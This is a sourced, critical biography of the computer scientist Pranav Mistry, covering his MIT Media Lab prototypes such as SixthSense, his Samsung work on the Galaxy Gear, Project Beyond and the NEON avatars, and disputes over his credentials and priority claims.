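# Pranav Mistry: a professional biography, from SixthSense at MIT to Samsung and the AI company TWO

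## Studies in India and at MIT, and his student inventions (until 2012)

Pranav Mistry (born 14 May 1981) is an Indian computer scientist and designer from Palanpur, a small town in northern Gujarat. He became widely known in 2009 for SixthSense, a camera and small projector that hang from the wearer's neck and respond to hand gestures. He later spent nine years at Samsung, and in 2021 he founded TWO, a company that builds multilingual AI models.

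### Degrees in India

Mistry writes on his website that he dropped out of architecture school before earning a bachelor's degree in computer science and engineering from Gujarat University. The news magazine Outlook India, in *Meet The Desigineer*, reports the same degree but from the Nirma Institute of Technology in Ahmedabad.

The two accounts are compatible, because Mistry almost certainly studied at Nirma and received his degree from Gujarat University. Indian universities can award degrees to students of affiliated colleges, which do the teaching. According to Nirma University's *Journey of 25 years of Excellence*, Nirma began as an institute affiliated to Gujarat University. EducationWorld's *Nirma University of Science and Technology* says the affiliation ended in April 2003, when the institute became part of Nirma University. Mistry had finished a master's degree by 2005, so he must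 have enrolled at Nirma well before the change.

IIT Bombay's short profile of him as a former student, *Mr. Pranav Mistry*, dates his Master of Design from the institute's Industrial Design Centre to 2005. He then worked for Microsoft as a user-experience researcher, studying how people use products so that designers could improve them. Mistry also lists Google, Carnegie Mellon University, NASA, UNESCO and Japan's science and technology agency among the organisations he "got chance to work with", a phrase that could cover anything from a salaried post to a short visit. His connection with the Japanese agency did lead to a paper on a robot controlled by blinking.

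### The Media Lab and the unfinished doctorate

Mistry went from Microsoft to the MIT Media Lab, a research laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where engineers, designers and artists build experimental technology. He was there by February 2008, when he published work that listed the lab as his address. He worked in the Fluid Interfaces group, which the computer scientist Pattie Maes headed. The MIT Media Lab's notice to applicants, *Fluid Interfaces*, describes the group's mission as integrating digital interfaces "more naturally into our physical lives". According to the notice, the group wants "hackers" with experience in programming and sensors and counts a background in design or art as a plus, so Mistry, a computer engineer with a design degree, was close to the ideal candidate.

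The group's work often refers to gestural interfaces, which let people control a computer with hand movements that a camera or sensor reads, and wearable computers, which people wear and can use while moving about. In *integrating information with the real world*, Mistry calls SixthSense a "wearable gestural interface". Most of his other student projects were used at a desk or table.

Mistry's first degree from MIT was a Master of Science. MIT's library record lists his 96-page thesis, *Quickies* (Mistry, 2008), with Maes as adviser. Mistry, who had earlier dropped out of architecture, received the degree from the School of Architecture and Planning, which houses the Media Lab's programme in Media Arts and Sciences.

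Mistry's own statements contradict reports that he has a doctorate from MIT. In *With Its Indic Language Arsenal, Can TWO AI Become The GPT Of The East?*, the Indian start-up news site Inc42 describes him as "armed with a PhD" from MIT, and other short biographies also credit him with one. But in 2010 the MIT Alumni Association called him "SM '08, a PhD candidate", and in July 2012 the company blog Nokia Connects quoted him giving the same status. After he moved to Samsung in 2012, he described himself as a former "final year PhD candidate" who wanted to go back one day and defend, "may be". (Defending means answering examiners' questions about a finished thesis, normally the last step before the degree.) By the time he left Samsung in 2021, he wrote that he might want to go back, or "may be not".

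Mistry completed the master's degree and reached the final year of the doctoral programme, but left without the doctorate. This follows his own account, which deserves more weight than a passing line in a company profile because he had no reason to understate his qualifications.

### Three prototypes from 2008

Besides SixthSense, Mistry built at least six systems with various partners at or around the Media Lab. All six reached a working prototype or demonstration, but none is known to have become a product. The table is based mostly on Mistry's list of his papers, *research . publications*, which omits BlinkBot.

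| Invention | What it does | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| TaPuMa | Map that responds to objects on its surface | Ambient Media and Systems, Quebec City, 2008 |
| Quickies | Paper notes with searchable digital copies | Intelligent User Interfaces, Canary Islands, 2008; Intelligent Environments, Seattle, 2008; master's thesis, 2008; HCI International, San Diego, 2009 |
| Inktuitive | Pen that draws on paper and in the air above it | Intelligent Environments, Seattle, 2008 |
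| BlinkBot | Robot that moves objects at a blink | User Interface Software and Technology, New York, 2010 |
| Mouseless | Mouse control with an empty hand | CHI, Vancouver, 2011 |
| Sparsh | Copying between devices by touch | CSCW, Hangzhou, 2011; CHI, Vancouver, 2011 |

TaPuMa, short for "tangible public map", lets travellers search a map using objects they carry instead of typed words. Mistry, Kuroki and Chang (2008) describe a table with a map projected onto it from above. When a traveller at an airport puts down a boarding pass, the map shows the way to the gate. A packet of cigarettes brings up smoking areas and shops that sell the brand, and a bank card brings up stores, cash machines and currency exchange. In the full design, a camera over the table identifies each object and tracks its position, while a radio reader underneath identifies the owner of an item such as a student card.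 The projector then displays the route or timetable at the right place on the map.

The team's first prototype was much simpler. They put a small electronic token into each of six everyday objects, including a boarding pass, a passport, a cup and a dollar bill, and set the objects on a Sensetable, a commercial table that detects the identity and position of such tokens. One program wrote the positions to a file, and another read the file and drew the graphics. The prototype therefore recognised only the tokens, not the objects themselves. A version with a camera, for visitors to the MIT campus, was still in development.

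Mistry and colleagues admit to problems that better cameras would not have solved: an object is an ambiguous search term, its meaning varies with age and culture, and people often carry nothing that represents what they want to find. IIT Bombay's claim that the map "can act as Google of physical world" is ambitious for six objects on a table.

Quickies, the subject of the master's thesis, addresses two problems with sticky notes: they get lost, and they can't send reminders. The paper *Quickies*, by Mistry and Maes, describes a pen with an ultrasound transmitter in its tip and two fixed sensors that pick up the signal. Sound takes longer to reach the farther sensor, so the computer can use the arrival times to locate the tip and store each stroke. Handwriting recognition turns the strokes into text, and another program uses ConceptNet, a database of common-sense facts, to help identify the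 kind of note.

Mistry and Maes had studied how people use sticky notes and interviewed users about what should happen to each kind of note. A to-do list is added to the one on the computer. A meeting goes into the calendar and triggers a text message 15 minutes before it starts, and a note to another person is sent as a text or an email.

To locate the physical note, the system uses an RFID tag on its back, a chip that sends a unique number to a nearby radio reader. In one of the paper's examples, a user labels a borrowed book "PATTIE'S BOOK", forgets about it, and searches for the name weeks later. The software shows the note and the place where a reader last detected its tag. This works only in a home or office fitted with several readers, and only for notes written within range of the pen's sensors, whereas ordinary sticky notes are popular largely because they need no special equipment.

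Inktuitive, a system for drawing in three dimensions, uses the same make of ultrasonic pen. Mistry, Sekiya and Bradshaw wanted architects to keep sketching on paper while a computer built the model (*Inktuitive*, 2008). The architect draws the outline of a building and then lifts the pen, and the outline rises into a block on an upright screen. A projector under the frosted-glass desk overlays the digital drawing on the paper. The architect rotates the view by turning a knob with the other hand.

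Ultrasound tracks the pen on the page. For the space above it, the team added infrared lights to the tip and mounted two webcams over the desk, with filters that let through only infrared. The lights appear at a slightly different horizontal position in each camera's image, and the difference (the disparity, $dx$) shrinks as the pen moves away from the cameras. The distance $D$ from the cameras follows from

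$$D = \frac{f}{dx},$$

where $f$ is the focal length measured in pixels. A calibration with five known points, the four corners of the work surface and one point at maximum height, supplies the scale and converts the result into a position above the desk. The cameras took ten pictures a second, and the software averaged three readings at a time to steady the line.

Drawing a straight line with the pen still takes a steady hand, and Mistry and colleagues concede that people point much less accurately in open air than against a surface. They suggest using upright rulers, or rotating the view so that the architect can work on the paper again. Rotating the view, however, gives up drawing in the air, the feature that set the pen apart. All three of these 2008 papers mention plans for user studies, but none reports one.

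### Mouseless

Mouseless, which the press picked up in July 2010, lets a person use a computer mouse that is not there. The science news site PhysOrg, in *Mouseless, the 'invisible' computer mouse (w/ Video)* (2010), credits it to Mistry, Liyan Chang and Maes. The process, according to MIT Media Lab's *Mouseless*, runs as follows:

1. An infrared laser in the computer shines through a cap that spreads the beam into a line. The result is a thin, invisible sheet of light just above the desk.
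2. The user rests a cupped hand on the desk, as if around a mouse. The hand interrupts the sheet, and the laser lights up the parts of it near the surface.
3. An infrared camera, also in the computer, records those parts as bright spots, and software picks the spots out of the image.
4. When the hand slides, the spots shift, and the software moves the cursor to match.
5. When a finger taps, the pattern of spots changes, and the software registers a click.

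A slightly longer version of the project text, *Mouseless* (2010), explains the last step. When the index finger taps, its spot changes size, and the software looks for that change. Because the sheet of light lies so close to the desk, even a small movement up or down makes a visible difference, and the camera doesn't need to follow the whole hand.

The prototype handled left and right clicks, dragging and scrolling. It cost about $20 to build, according to the MIT Alumni Association, but that gives little idea of what a finished product would have cost. Mistry hoped to add zooming and perhaps new gestures. In *Invisible computer mouse is perfect accessory for mimes*, the do-it-yourself magazine Make noted that the team did not appear to have released any source code, so hobbyists would have had to write their own.

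A reader commenting on the alumni article reasonably asked why anyone who has to pretend to hold a mouse should not just use one. Mouseless users don't have to carry a mouse, but they still need a flat surface and cannot feel a button under their finger. The stronger argument for Mouseless was the gestures that Mistry had not yet added, since an ordinary mouse cannot detect the shape of a hand.

### BlinkBot and Sparsh

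BlinkBot lets a person direct a small robot with their eyes, without using their hands. Mistry built it with Kentaro Ishii, Masahiko Inami and Takeo Igarashi in a project of the Japan Science and Technology Agency. *BlinkBot* (Mistry, Ishii and colleagues, 2010) describes a demonstration in which a person looks at an object, blinks on purpose, looks at another spot on the floor and blinks again. The robot then pushes the object there.

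The user wears a controller with an infrared laser that points roughly where the user is looking, since it follows the direction of the head and not the eyes. A camera overhead finds the laser's spot, and a projector draws a circle around the selected object so that the user can check the choice. A light sensor on the controller detects deliberate blinks and ignores natural ones, which would otherwise start the robot moving every few seconds.

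Mistry and colleagues deliberately kept the robot's task easy. They attached printed markers to the objects so that a second camera could read their position and orientation, and confined everything to an area of three metres by four. The robot drives behind the object and pushes it. The two-page paper demonstrates a way of giving commands but includes no figures on how often the system picked the wrong object or missed a blink.

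Sparsh, named after the Hindi word for touch, lets a user copy something from one device to another by touch. For example, the user can touch an address in a text message and then touch the search bar of a map on a laptop, where the address appears. Mistry (2011) also describes copying photographs from a camera to a tablet and a video from a phone to a television.

Mistry, Nanayakkara and Maes explain in *Touch and Copy, Touch and Paste* that Sparsh transfers data through the cloud, meaning remote computers that both devices reach over the internet, and that the copied item is only "conceptually saved in the user". No data passes through anyone's body, although one of the Sparsh papers is titled "Passing Data using the Body as a Medium". The first touch selects what to copy, and the second selects where to put it. Sparsh is in effect a shared clipboard. Its novelty is the gesture, which lets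 the user think of carrying the item across the room in a fingertip, without attaching a file, choosing a recipient or plugging in a cable.

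## SixthSense, the 2009 TED talks and the honours that followed

Mistry was already well known for SixthSense when he showed Sparsh. SixthSense is a wearable device that turns a wall, a newspaper or a hand into a computer screen and lets wearers use their fingers instead of a mouse. Mistry, Maes and Chang (2009) presented it in April 2009 at CHI, a leading conference on how people use computers. Their paper, *WUW*, uses an earlier name for the device, short for "wear ur world".

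Accounts differ on who had the idea for SixthSense. According to Popular Science's *Heightened Reality* (2009), Maes thought of it in October 2008 while discussing g-speak, a system that lets people control large displays by moving their hands in the air. She wanted something cheaper and portable, and Mistry built a prototype in three weeks. In TED Blog's *An interview with Pranav Mistry genius* (2009), Mistry said he took the project "from the idea, the concept" and developed both the software and the hardware, with Maes as his adviser. He later said he first thought about it at the beginning of 2008.

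The paper fits Maes's version at least partly, because it compares WUW with g-speak and cites g-speak's need for ten infrared cameras and expensive equipment as a drawback. The idea probably grew out of conversations between Maes and Mistry. Mistry did most of the building, as Maes herself told audiences.

### From a finger movement to a picture on the wall

The prototype in the paper has a pocket projector and an ordinary webcam mounted on a hat, with cables running to a laptop in the wearer's backpack. The wearer puts a different-coloured whiteboard marker cap on each thumb and index finger. The caps make the fingers much easier to track, because the software can find a patch of bright colour without having to recognise a hand.

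According to Popular Science, the software filters out the background and tracks the horizontal and vertical position of each colour in the video frame over time. It then compares the movement or arrangement of the caps with its stored gestures.

Some of these gestures come from touchscreens, such as moving the fingers apart to enlarge a map. Others are poses, such as pressing the palms together in the Indian greeting *namaste*, which brings back the home screen. The wearer can also draw symbols in the air with an index finger. A star opens the weather, an "@" opens email and an "X" undoes the last action.

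To take a photograph, the wearer makes a rectangle by touching each index finger to the opposite thumb, which brings the four coloured caps together in two pairs in the camera's image. The software recognises this as the "framing" gesture, starts the photo program and takes a picture of the scene in front of the wearer. Nothing in the paper suggests that the software crops the photograph to the frame made by the fingers. Later, the wearer can project the pictures onto any wall and flick through them by hand.

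Unlike a wall, a newspaper or a cup moves, so the projected image has to move with it. Mistry and colleagues handled this with coloured markers or patterns printed on the object beforehand. The projector added its own markers, and the software aligned the two sets. An ordinary newspaper might therefore need preparation before it could show video. For books, the software photographed the cover, looked for a match among cover images online and projected the book's Amazon rating onto it. SixthSense could also project onto the wearer's body. Drawing a circle on the wrist produced a watch face, and the palm could hold a telephone keypad.

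The parts cost about $350, but press reports tended to omit that this excluded the laptop. The Christian Science Monitor's *Sixth Sense* (2009) gives the same price for a camera, projector and battery pack that plug into a mobile phone, and Maes also described a phone as the device's computer. Yet Popular Science still described a laptop in a backpack in May 2009, and the code the project eventually released ran only on Windows. If a phone ever did all the computing, it probably did so only for a limited set of functions.

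The paper reports no formal user test. Mistry and colleagues had spent two months collecting informal comments, which they call "very positive", and planned a proper study. They also give no figures on how often the software misread a gesture or failed to identify an object. They expected a pendant to look less odd in public than the hat and to work better, because the body moves less than the head.

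### Two talks in one year

Maes introduced SixthSense to the wider public in February 2009 at TED, a conference in Long Beach, California. TED put the talk online as *Meet the SixthSense interaction* (Maes and Mistry, 2009). Maes spoke and wore the pendant version, while Mistry appeared in a film that showed what it could do.

Maes spoke about information that people would like to have but rarely stop to look up. In the film, Mistry picks up a packet of paper towels in a supermarket, and a coloured light on the packet shows him how well it meets his criteria. A boarding pass shows that his flight is late. In another example, which Maes called "more controversial", the wearer meets someone and the projector displays words from that person's blog and web pages. She called Mistry the genius behind the system, and the audience gave him a standing ovation. She also said that the device was unfinished.

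Mistry gave his own talk, *The thrilling potential of SixthSense technology*, in November 2009 at TEDIndia in Mysore. He presented SixthSense as the latest step in about eight years of experiments (Mistry, 2009). The first was a motion sensor he had made for two dollars from the rollers of two computer mice. His sticky notes, three-dimensional pen and map had all brought something physical into the computer. With SixthSense he wanted to do the reverse and put digital information into the physical world. He had begun by cutting a hole in a bicycle helmet to hold a projector, and added the camera when he realised he also wanted to control the picture.

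In the talk, Mistry also presented a newer invention, a tablet computer made from a sheet of paper. A camera can follow a finger across the page but cannot reliably distinguish touching the paper from hovering just above it. Mistry took the microphone out of a webcam and clipped it to the sheet so that the software could detect each touch by its sound. He showed films playing on the paper and a racing game that he steered by moving the sheet. He also appeared to pinch information off the page and drop it onto his desktop computer.

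Chris Anderson, the head of TED, came on stage afterwards. According to the transcript on the subtitling site Amara, he told Mistry that, judging by the people TED had seen, he was "one of the two or three best inventors in the world right now". Anderson had seen many inventors on stage, so his opinion carries some weight, but he was complimenting a speaker at his own event after watching a demonstration, and he had not tested the device.

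Demonstrations have long been part of the culture of the Media Lab, which had a saying in the 1980s, "Demo or die!" (Eckel, Ernst and Schröter, 2023). *Tech*, their journal issue on technology demonstrations, includes a study by Katharina Rein of how presentations of gestural interfaces borrow from stage magic. In 2009, Popular Science had likewise compared watching Mistry to "witnessing a magic show".

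Madeleine Clare Elish, a graduate student in MIT's Comparative Media Studies programme in 2009, wrote an early paper on films of this kind, *Responsible storytelling: communicating research in video demos* (2011). *Youtubization of Research* (Both, 2014) cites Elish in noting how little attention scholars of science and technology had paid to such videos. It then presents an argument by the anthropologist Lucy Suchman that a film turns a single performance into a lasting one, so viewers assume that something that may have worked once will always work.

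Millions of people have watched SixthSense identify books and respond to gestures without a mistake, but the paper has no measurements of how often it worked that well.

### The promise to release the code

Anderson also asked Mistry whether he was planning a company. Mistry said several of the Media Lab's corporate sponsors were interested, but he wanted anyone to be able to build the device. He promised to make the software open source (free for people to use and change), "maybe starting next month". Rediff's *MIT grad Mistry to make digital 'SixthSense' open source* (2009) gave the schedule as "the next few months". Mistry did not want to wait for a commercial version. Boing Boing (2009) quoted him as saying, "I want people to make their own system. Why not?"

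They had to wait much longer than a month. Mistry's project page, with a copyright date of 2010, still listed the building instructions as "coming soon". The earliest date for the code is 5 September 2011, 22 months after the talk. It comes from Wikipedia's *SixthSense* (2011), which gives that date with its link to the code on Google Code, a site where programmers shared software.

The result was a working draft for programmers. According to the notes with a later copy, GitHub's *SixthSense*, the code runs only on Windows and has trouble on 64-bit systems, which were by then standard on new PCs. Detailed documentation was "in progress", and a version for Android phones was "nowhere near complete". The notes include a suggestion that newcomers learn the code by tidying its indentation. Mistry kept his promise, but a hobbyist inspired by the talk would have needed some programming skill and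 a good deal of patience to get the device running.

### Steve Mann's earlier devices

Steve Mann, a Canadian engineer, had combined many of the same components before Mistry arrived at MIT. As a student at the Media Lab in the 1990s, he built and wore computers with cameras and a display mounted on his head. His 1997 article in the magazine IEEE Computer is usually cited for a gesture that let the wearer select an object by outlining it with a finger.

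In 2000 Mann published a paper on Telepointer, a camera and projector worn at the neck. It let a person in another place see what the wearer saw and point at things in the scene. He used the name "Sixth Sense" for devices of this kind in his 2001 book *Cyborg*, eight years before Maes's talk.

People noticed the resemblance quickly. In March 2009, a critical blog post, *Sixth Sense only slightly lamer than VR*, compared the TED demonstration to Mann's "sad exploits as a cyborg". Wikipedia's 2011 text called Mistry's concept "similar to" Telepointer. Other accounts have since named Mann as the original developer of SixthSense and Mistry as someone who developed it further.

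That stronger claim depends heavily on Mann's own writings. The Telepointer paper, published nine years before WUW, supports it for the neck-worn camera and projector. The evidence is thinner that Mann used coloured tape to track fingers in 1997, the detail that would bring his work closest to Mistry's. Besides Mann's article of that year, the only references for it are a company's blog post about him and a 2014 student thesis, both published after SixthSense became famous. Telepointer's full title also describes it as "hands-free", while SixthSense depends on the wearer's hands.

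None of the 22 references in the WUW paper is to Mann. The paper does cite other wearable devices, including the Gesture Pendant, a camera system from 2000 with its own infrared light, and earlier work on projecting images onto everyday surfaces. Mann's Telepointer was closer to SixthSense than much of this work and should have been cited. Maes was already running a research group at MIT in the 1990s, so she very likely knew of Mann's work. Neither she nor Mistry is known to have replied publicly to the claim that Mann came first.

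Mann has the better claim to the basic arrangement of a camera and projector hanging from the neck, and he used the name in print first. But "sixth sense" is such a common phrase that Maes and Mistry could easily have chosen it independently. Mistry's contribution was to combine the camera and projector with a large set of hand gestures and information from the web, using parts that anyone could buy. He had an advantage over Mann because small battery-powered projectors were new to the shops in 2009.

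### Why nobody could buy one

In 2009 a commercial version looked possible. Maes told the TED audience that the device would cost no more than a mobile phone if mass-produced. Popular Science reported that Mistry would spend that summer working with Samsung engineers to fit the system into a phone with a built-in projector. MIT was also seeking a patent. But ITBusiness.ca reported that the device had no release date, and The Christian Science Monitor reported that it had no business model. Samsung did not go on to release a phone with SixthSense.

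Some of the obstacles were technical. According to *All the worlds a screen*, an article on the optics site Photonics, a product would have to be smaller and sturdier and might need better image processing so that users could leave their fingers bare. The wearer also had to stand still to keep the projected picture steady, according to the March 2009 blog post, and the small projectors of the time were too dim for a sunny street.

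The same post raised the more damaging objection, asking why people who already carried a phone with a screen and a camera would want a projector as well, and why they would want to wave their arms in public. A friendly article in The Christian Science Monitor likewise concluded that SixthSense did not yet offer much more than a phone with internet access.

Mistry told TED Blog that his team had considered glasses and even contact lenses, but chose a projector because they wanted the information to look like part of the object. Projection also lets several people see and use the same picture, which is useful around a table but a problem when the wearer is reading email. Most of what people do on a phone is private, and a phone works without a nearby surface to project onto.

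The way Mistry and MIT shared the invention may also have made it less attractive to investors. MIT Technology Licensing Office's *WUW* lists it as "Non-Exclusively Licensed", which means MIT could license it to more than one company. With the code also free, any manufacturer had little protection against competitors. But phones probably mattered more. Companies often accept competition when people want the product, and by the time the code came out, phones could do most of what Maes had shown, on a screen that stayed still.

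### Honours

Most of Mistry's honours came within a few years of the TED talks, and the two from 2009 were explicitly for SixthSense.

| Year | Honour | Awarding body | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Invention Award | Popular Science | SixthSense, with Maes and Mistry both named as inventors |
| 2009 | TR35, a list of 35 innovators under 35 | MIT Technology Review | SixthSense, for adding digital information to the real world |
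| 2010 | Creativity 50 | Creativity magazine | One of the year's most influential and inspiring creative people |
| 2013 | Young Global Leader | World Economic Forum | Selection for its programme for leaders under 40 |

IIT Bombay also gave him an alumni award. Magazines put him on several other lists, including Asian Scientist's 15 scientists to watch (2011) and India Today's 37 "Indians of Tomorrow" (2012).

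Biographies often credit the Invention Award to Mistry alone, although Popular Science named Maes first. MIT Technology Review (2009) belongs to the university where Mistry was studying, so the TR35 was partly recognition from his own institution. Both awards went to a prototype less than a year old, when the planned user study and the public code were still to come. By the time the World Economic Forum chose him in 2013, he had left MIT for Samsung.

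## Nine years at Samsung: Galaxy Gear, STAR Labs and NEON (2012 to 2021)

Mistry joined Samsung in 2012 as a director of research in Silicon Valley. He headed the Think Tank Team, which developed ideas for new products at Samsung Research America. When he left in 2021, he was running STAR Labs, which Samsung owned and funded but which made nothing for Samsung's own devices.

### Posts and promotions

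| Date | Post |
|---|---|
| 2012 | Director of research, Samsung Research America, and head of the Think Tank Team |
| December 2014 | Vice president, Samsung Electronics |
| October 2019 | President and CEO, STAR Labs |
| January 2020 | Senior vice president, while still running STAR Labs |

Reports differ on some of the titles and dates. According to the Embassy of India in Seoul's *IIT / MIT grad, 33, Appointed Samsung Vice-President*, Mistry was the youngest of 122 new executives when he became a vice president. Mishra's *Samsung Electronics promotes Pranav Mistry to global vice president* reported the promotion in December 2014. FPJ's *Pranav Mistry appointed as President and CEO of STAR Labs* lists him as global vice president only from May 2017. The 2014 report is better evidence for the promotion, though his duties may have changed in 2017.

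Mistry announced his STAR Labs role on LinkedIn on 26 October 2019. Three months later, Samsung made him a senior vice president in its annual reshuffle, according to The Weekend Leader's *Samsung promotes 162 execs as follow-up to leadership rejig*. Kim calls the new rank "executive vice president" in *'Samsung's Youngest Executive' Indian Scientist Leaves Samsung Electronics*, probably because Korean executive ranks have no fixed English translation.

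### Galaxy Gear

Samsung unveiled the Galaxy Gear, its first smartwatch under the Galaxy name, in Berlin on 4 September 2013. According to Michael R.'s *GALAXY Gear* (2013), the company had been trying to put a phone on the wrist since 1999. It made one watch phone that year, cancelled another in 2003 before it went on sale, and tried again in 2009. Those three were meant to replace an ordinary phone, while the Gear was an accessory to one.

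The watch connected to the phone by Bluetooth and showed calls, texts and other alerts on a 1.63-inch screen. It could preview an email, but the screen was too small to read comfortably. If the wearer picked up the phone, a feature called Smart Relay opened the same email there. The wearer could make calls through the watch and answer them by raising a hand to the ear. A 1.9-megapixel camera in the strap took photographs and ten-second videos. According to Samsung (2013), the phone locked itself when the watch was more than 1.5 metres away and unlocked when the two were close again.

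Mistry presented the watch on stage. Reviewed's *Samsung's Vision of the Future (of Your Wrist)* quotes his summary of how to use it: "Check it on your wrist and grab your phone." At first, the $299 watch had to be paired with the Galaxy Note 3, a large phone that Samsung launched alongside it, so it was of little use to anyone with a different phone.

DNA India's *Palanpuri boy reinvents the humble watch* credits the Think Tank Team with conceiving and designing the Gear. Mistry went further in a January 2020 interview carried by MacSurfer, calling it "completely my baby, from design to technology". Samsung's press release quotes JK Shin, then the head of the mobile division, but doesn't name a designer. Mistry evidently led the design, and Samsung valued his part enough to have him present the watch. But "completely" is hard to accept for a product that a company of 270,000 people engineered,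 manufactured and launched in more than 140 countries.

The Gear kept little of SixthSense. It had no projector, and most of what it displayed came from the phone. But both devices put a camera on the body, and Gear users could answer a call by lifting a hand, the kind of gesture Mistry had worked on as a student. Michael R. hoped the watch's camera would one day translate a Japanese menu, and was surprised that Samsung had not shown more of this.

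Reviews of the watch were harsh. Elmer-DeWitt (2013) collected critics' verdicts in *Death by review*, including David Pogue's in The New York Times: "Nobody will buy this watch, and nobody should." Pogue did find something worthwhile "under all the rubble". Many critics disliked the watch's dependence on a phone, which Mistry had presented as the point of it.

It is uncertain how many people bought the Galaxy Gear. In November 2013 a Samsung executive told Reuters that the company had sold 800,000 in two months, while Business Korea had put the total below 50,000. A Samsung spokesperson then confirmed to The Next Web that the larger figure counted watches shipped, not watches sold to consumers (*Samsung says it has shipped 800,000 Galaxy Gears in two months*, 2013). The smaller figure may have covered only South Korea, according to Engadget's *Samsung boasts 800,000 Galaxy Gear smartwatch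 sales in two months* (2013). Some British carriers also gave the watch away with a Note 3 contract, so even an accurate sales figure would include people who had not chosen to pay for it.

Buyers returned about 30% of the Gears sold in Best Buy stores, according to a leaked document from the American retailer reported by VentureBeat. The figure covers one chain in one country and dates from the first weeks, when few phones worked with the watch. Smith noted in *Who's keeping watch?* that Samsung was about to add support for the Galaxy S3, S4 and Note 2. That would have addressed the most obvious complaint, but not the price or the clumsy look. Samsung replaced the Gear with the Gear 2 in February 2014, less than six months after the launch in Berlin.

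### Project Beyond

Mistry's next widely reported project was a camera for virtual reality. Samsung's Gear VR headset held a phone in front of the wearer's eyes and changed the picture as the wearer's head turned. It needed films that people could look around in, but ordinary cameras record in only one direction.

Samsung announced Project Beyond on 12 November 2014. The device was a disc with 16 cameras around its rim, in eight pairs 45 degrees apart, and one more on top, according to XinReality's *Project Beyond*. The cameras in each pair recorded the scene from slightly different positions, as a person's eyes do, so the headset could show each eye a different image to give an impression of depth. Software joined the images from all the pairs into a panorama, which is harder than joining flat photographs because the seams have to match for both eyes at once.

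Each complete frame had 35 megapixels, and the camera processed about a gigapixel a second, or just under 30 frames a second, a normal speed for video. Road to VR's *SDC 2014* (2014) gives the data rate as 25 gigabits a second. Viewers could look in any direction, but they could not walk around or lean to see behind something, because the cameras recorded from a single spot.

At the announcement, Samsung showed 3D video sent from a beach. "We're going to put it all over the world," Mistry said, in a remark HEXUS quotes from CNET. Samsung did not sell the camera and planned to use it to make films for Gear VR owners. In 2017 the company launched the 360 Round, a professional camera with the same arrangement of eight pairs of lenses and one facing upward, so it very probably reused the design under a new name. Samsung dropped the Gear VR headset in 2020.

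### STAR Labs and the "artificial human"

STAR Labs is short for Samsung Technology and Advanced Research Labs. Mistry stressed its independence, telling the reporter in the MacSurfer interview that nobody else at Samsung knew what he was about to show or could stop him. He acknowledged that Samsung owned the laboratory "right now". Smith and Tibken (2020), in *Samsung's new Neon AIs are "independent but virtual living beings"*, add that Samsung paid for the work and that Mistry hoped to bring in other investors. Samsung promoted him two weeks after this first public showing. He was probably free to direct the research, but he depended on Samsung for his funding and his rank.

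STAR Labs introduced its first project, NEON, in January 2020 at CES, the consumer electronics show in Las Vegas. The name combines "neo" and "human". According to designboom, STAR Labs defined a NEON as a computer-generated being that looks and behaves like a real person and can show emotions and intelligence. NEONs appeared life-size on a screen, and Mistry did not expect them to have physical bodies for at least 25 or 30 years.

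STAR Labs insisted that a NEON was not a voice assistant like Siri or Alexa. An assistant is one character that answers everybody's questions, usually with information from the internet, whereas each NEON was to have its own name, face and personality, and to remember only the people it had met. Customers could not redesign it. According to Smith and Tibken, the company said that rudeness might upset or anger a NEON.

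Mistry's plans for businesses made this distinction less clear. Asian Voice's *Do we need artificial humans?* (2020) retells an interview in which he imagined a bank in Andhra Pradesh, in southern India, that "hires" a NEON to serve customers in Telugu. The bank would connect its specialist knowledge to the avatar. A NEON in that job would have a face, but it would answer questions from a database, much as an assistant does.

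NEON had two announced components. Core R3, named for "reality, realtime, responsive", generated the avatar's face, body, voice and movements. Spectra, which was meant to supply intelligence, learning, emotions and memory, was not ready. "My NEON, right now, does not know when to smile," Mistry told Rajan in *'Virtual human' NEONs*, an explainer from The Indian Express. Without Spectra, a NEON also would not recognise someone it had met the day before.

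The team built Core R3 in stages over about four months. It began by locating landmarks on faces in existing videos and writing code to move them, according to Tom's Guide's *Neon*. Next it trained a model on one colleague's face until the copy was hard to tell from the original. Other people could then speak through the copy, much as in a deepfake, a video in which software gives one person the face of another. Finally, the team went beyond deepfakes by making a system that produced expressions and mouth movements without a person driving them. Mistry said the system calculated every smile afresh, so no two would be identical.

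### What visitors saw at CES

Before the show, STAR Labs had released videos of fluent, lifelike people, and similar footage played on the booth's screens. Paste's *Samsung's Neon "Artificial Humans" Sum Up the Empty Hype of CES* quotes small notices there that described the scenes as "fictionalized and simulated for illustrative purposes only". Engadget's *Neon's 'artificial human' avatars could not live up to the CES hype* (2020) concluded that the early videos were recordings of humans. Mistry told the MacSurfer interviewer that the booth footage was entirely computer-generated but rendered in advance. The notices fit either explanation, and in both cases the most impressive footage did not come from a system responding live.

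The live demonstration was much more modest. Mistry introduced three avatars: Karen, an airline worker; Cathy, a yoga instructor; and Maya, a student. Staff controlled all three from a tablet, with a button to make an avatar laugh and sliders for details such as the eyebrows. Gizmodo Australia (2020) described the faces as very realistic and reported a murmur from the crowd when they moved. A fourth avatar spoke English, Chinese and Korean, then stopped responding properly to commands. Mistry apologised and promised to fix it for later sessions.

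Mistry had claimed that a NEON could respond within a few milliseconds. Android Authority's *The Neon 'artificial human' presentation at CES 2020 was a trainwreck* (2020) reported that it took a few seconds to react to a button. He may have meant the time Core R3 needed to draw a movement, but people in a conversation notice only the wait for a reply.

In another session, an avatar answered a few light questions from the audience. Engadget thought its answers were no better than a decent online chatbot's, and that its mouth looked rough and its eyes lifeless. According to Smith and Tibken, a CNET reporter who spoke to an avatar was more impressed by the possibilities than by the result. Digital Trends was kinder and admired the nerve it took to show something so early.

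Android Authority compared the tablet controls to pressing a button to make Mario jump, and objected even more to the sales pitch. Mistry had told the audience that NEON was "not a product" and that not everything had to be about profit. Soon afterwards he showed a slide about virtual bank tellers and said he was looking for partners. The reporter found it absurd to seek investment from a room full of journalists, but Engadget reported that the room was also packed with people from banks, resorts and retailers.

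When the MacSurfer interviewer asked about the business model, Mistry said he wanted to be remembered for a contribution to the world, like Einstein or Picasso. Pressed again, he said the company would probably license NEONs and was not claiming to be a charity. His better defence was that the project was only four months old and people should come back in a year. That excuses a frozen avatar but not the publicity, since STAR Labs chose when to announce NEON and what to put in the videos.

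### His case for human-like machines

Mistry argued that people should not have to adapt to computers. "We are becoming more like machines, rather than the other way around," he said at CES, according to Asian Voice. He had earlier worked on Gujarati keyboards in India, and he described NEON as part of the same effort to have machines learn human language. He wanted technology to be usable even by people who could not read or write.

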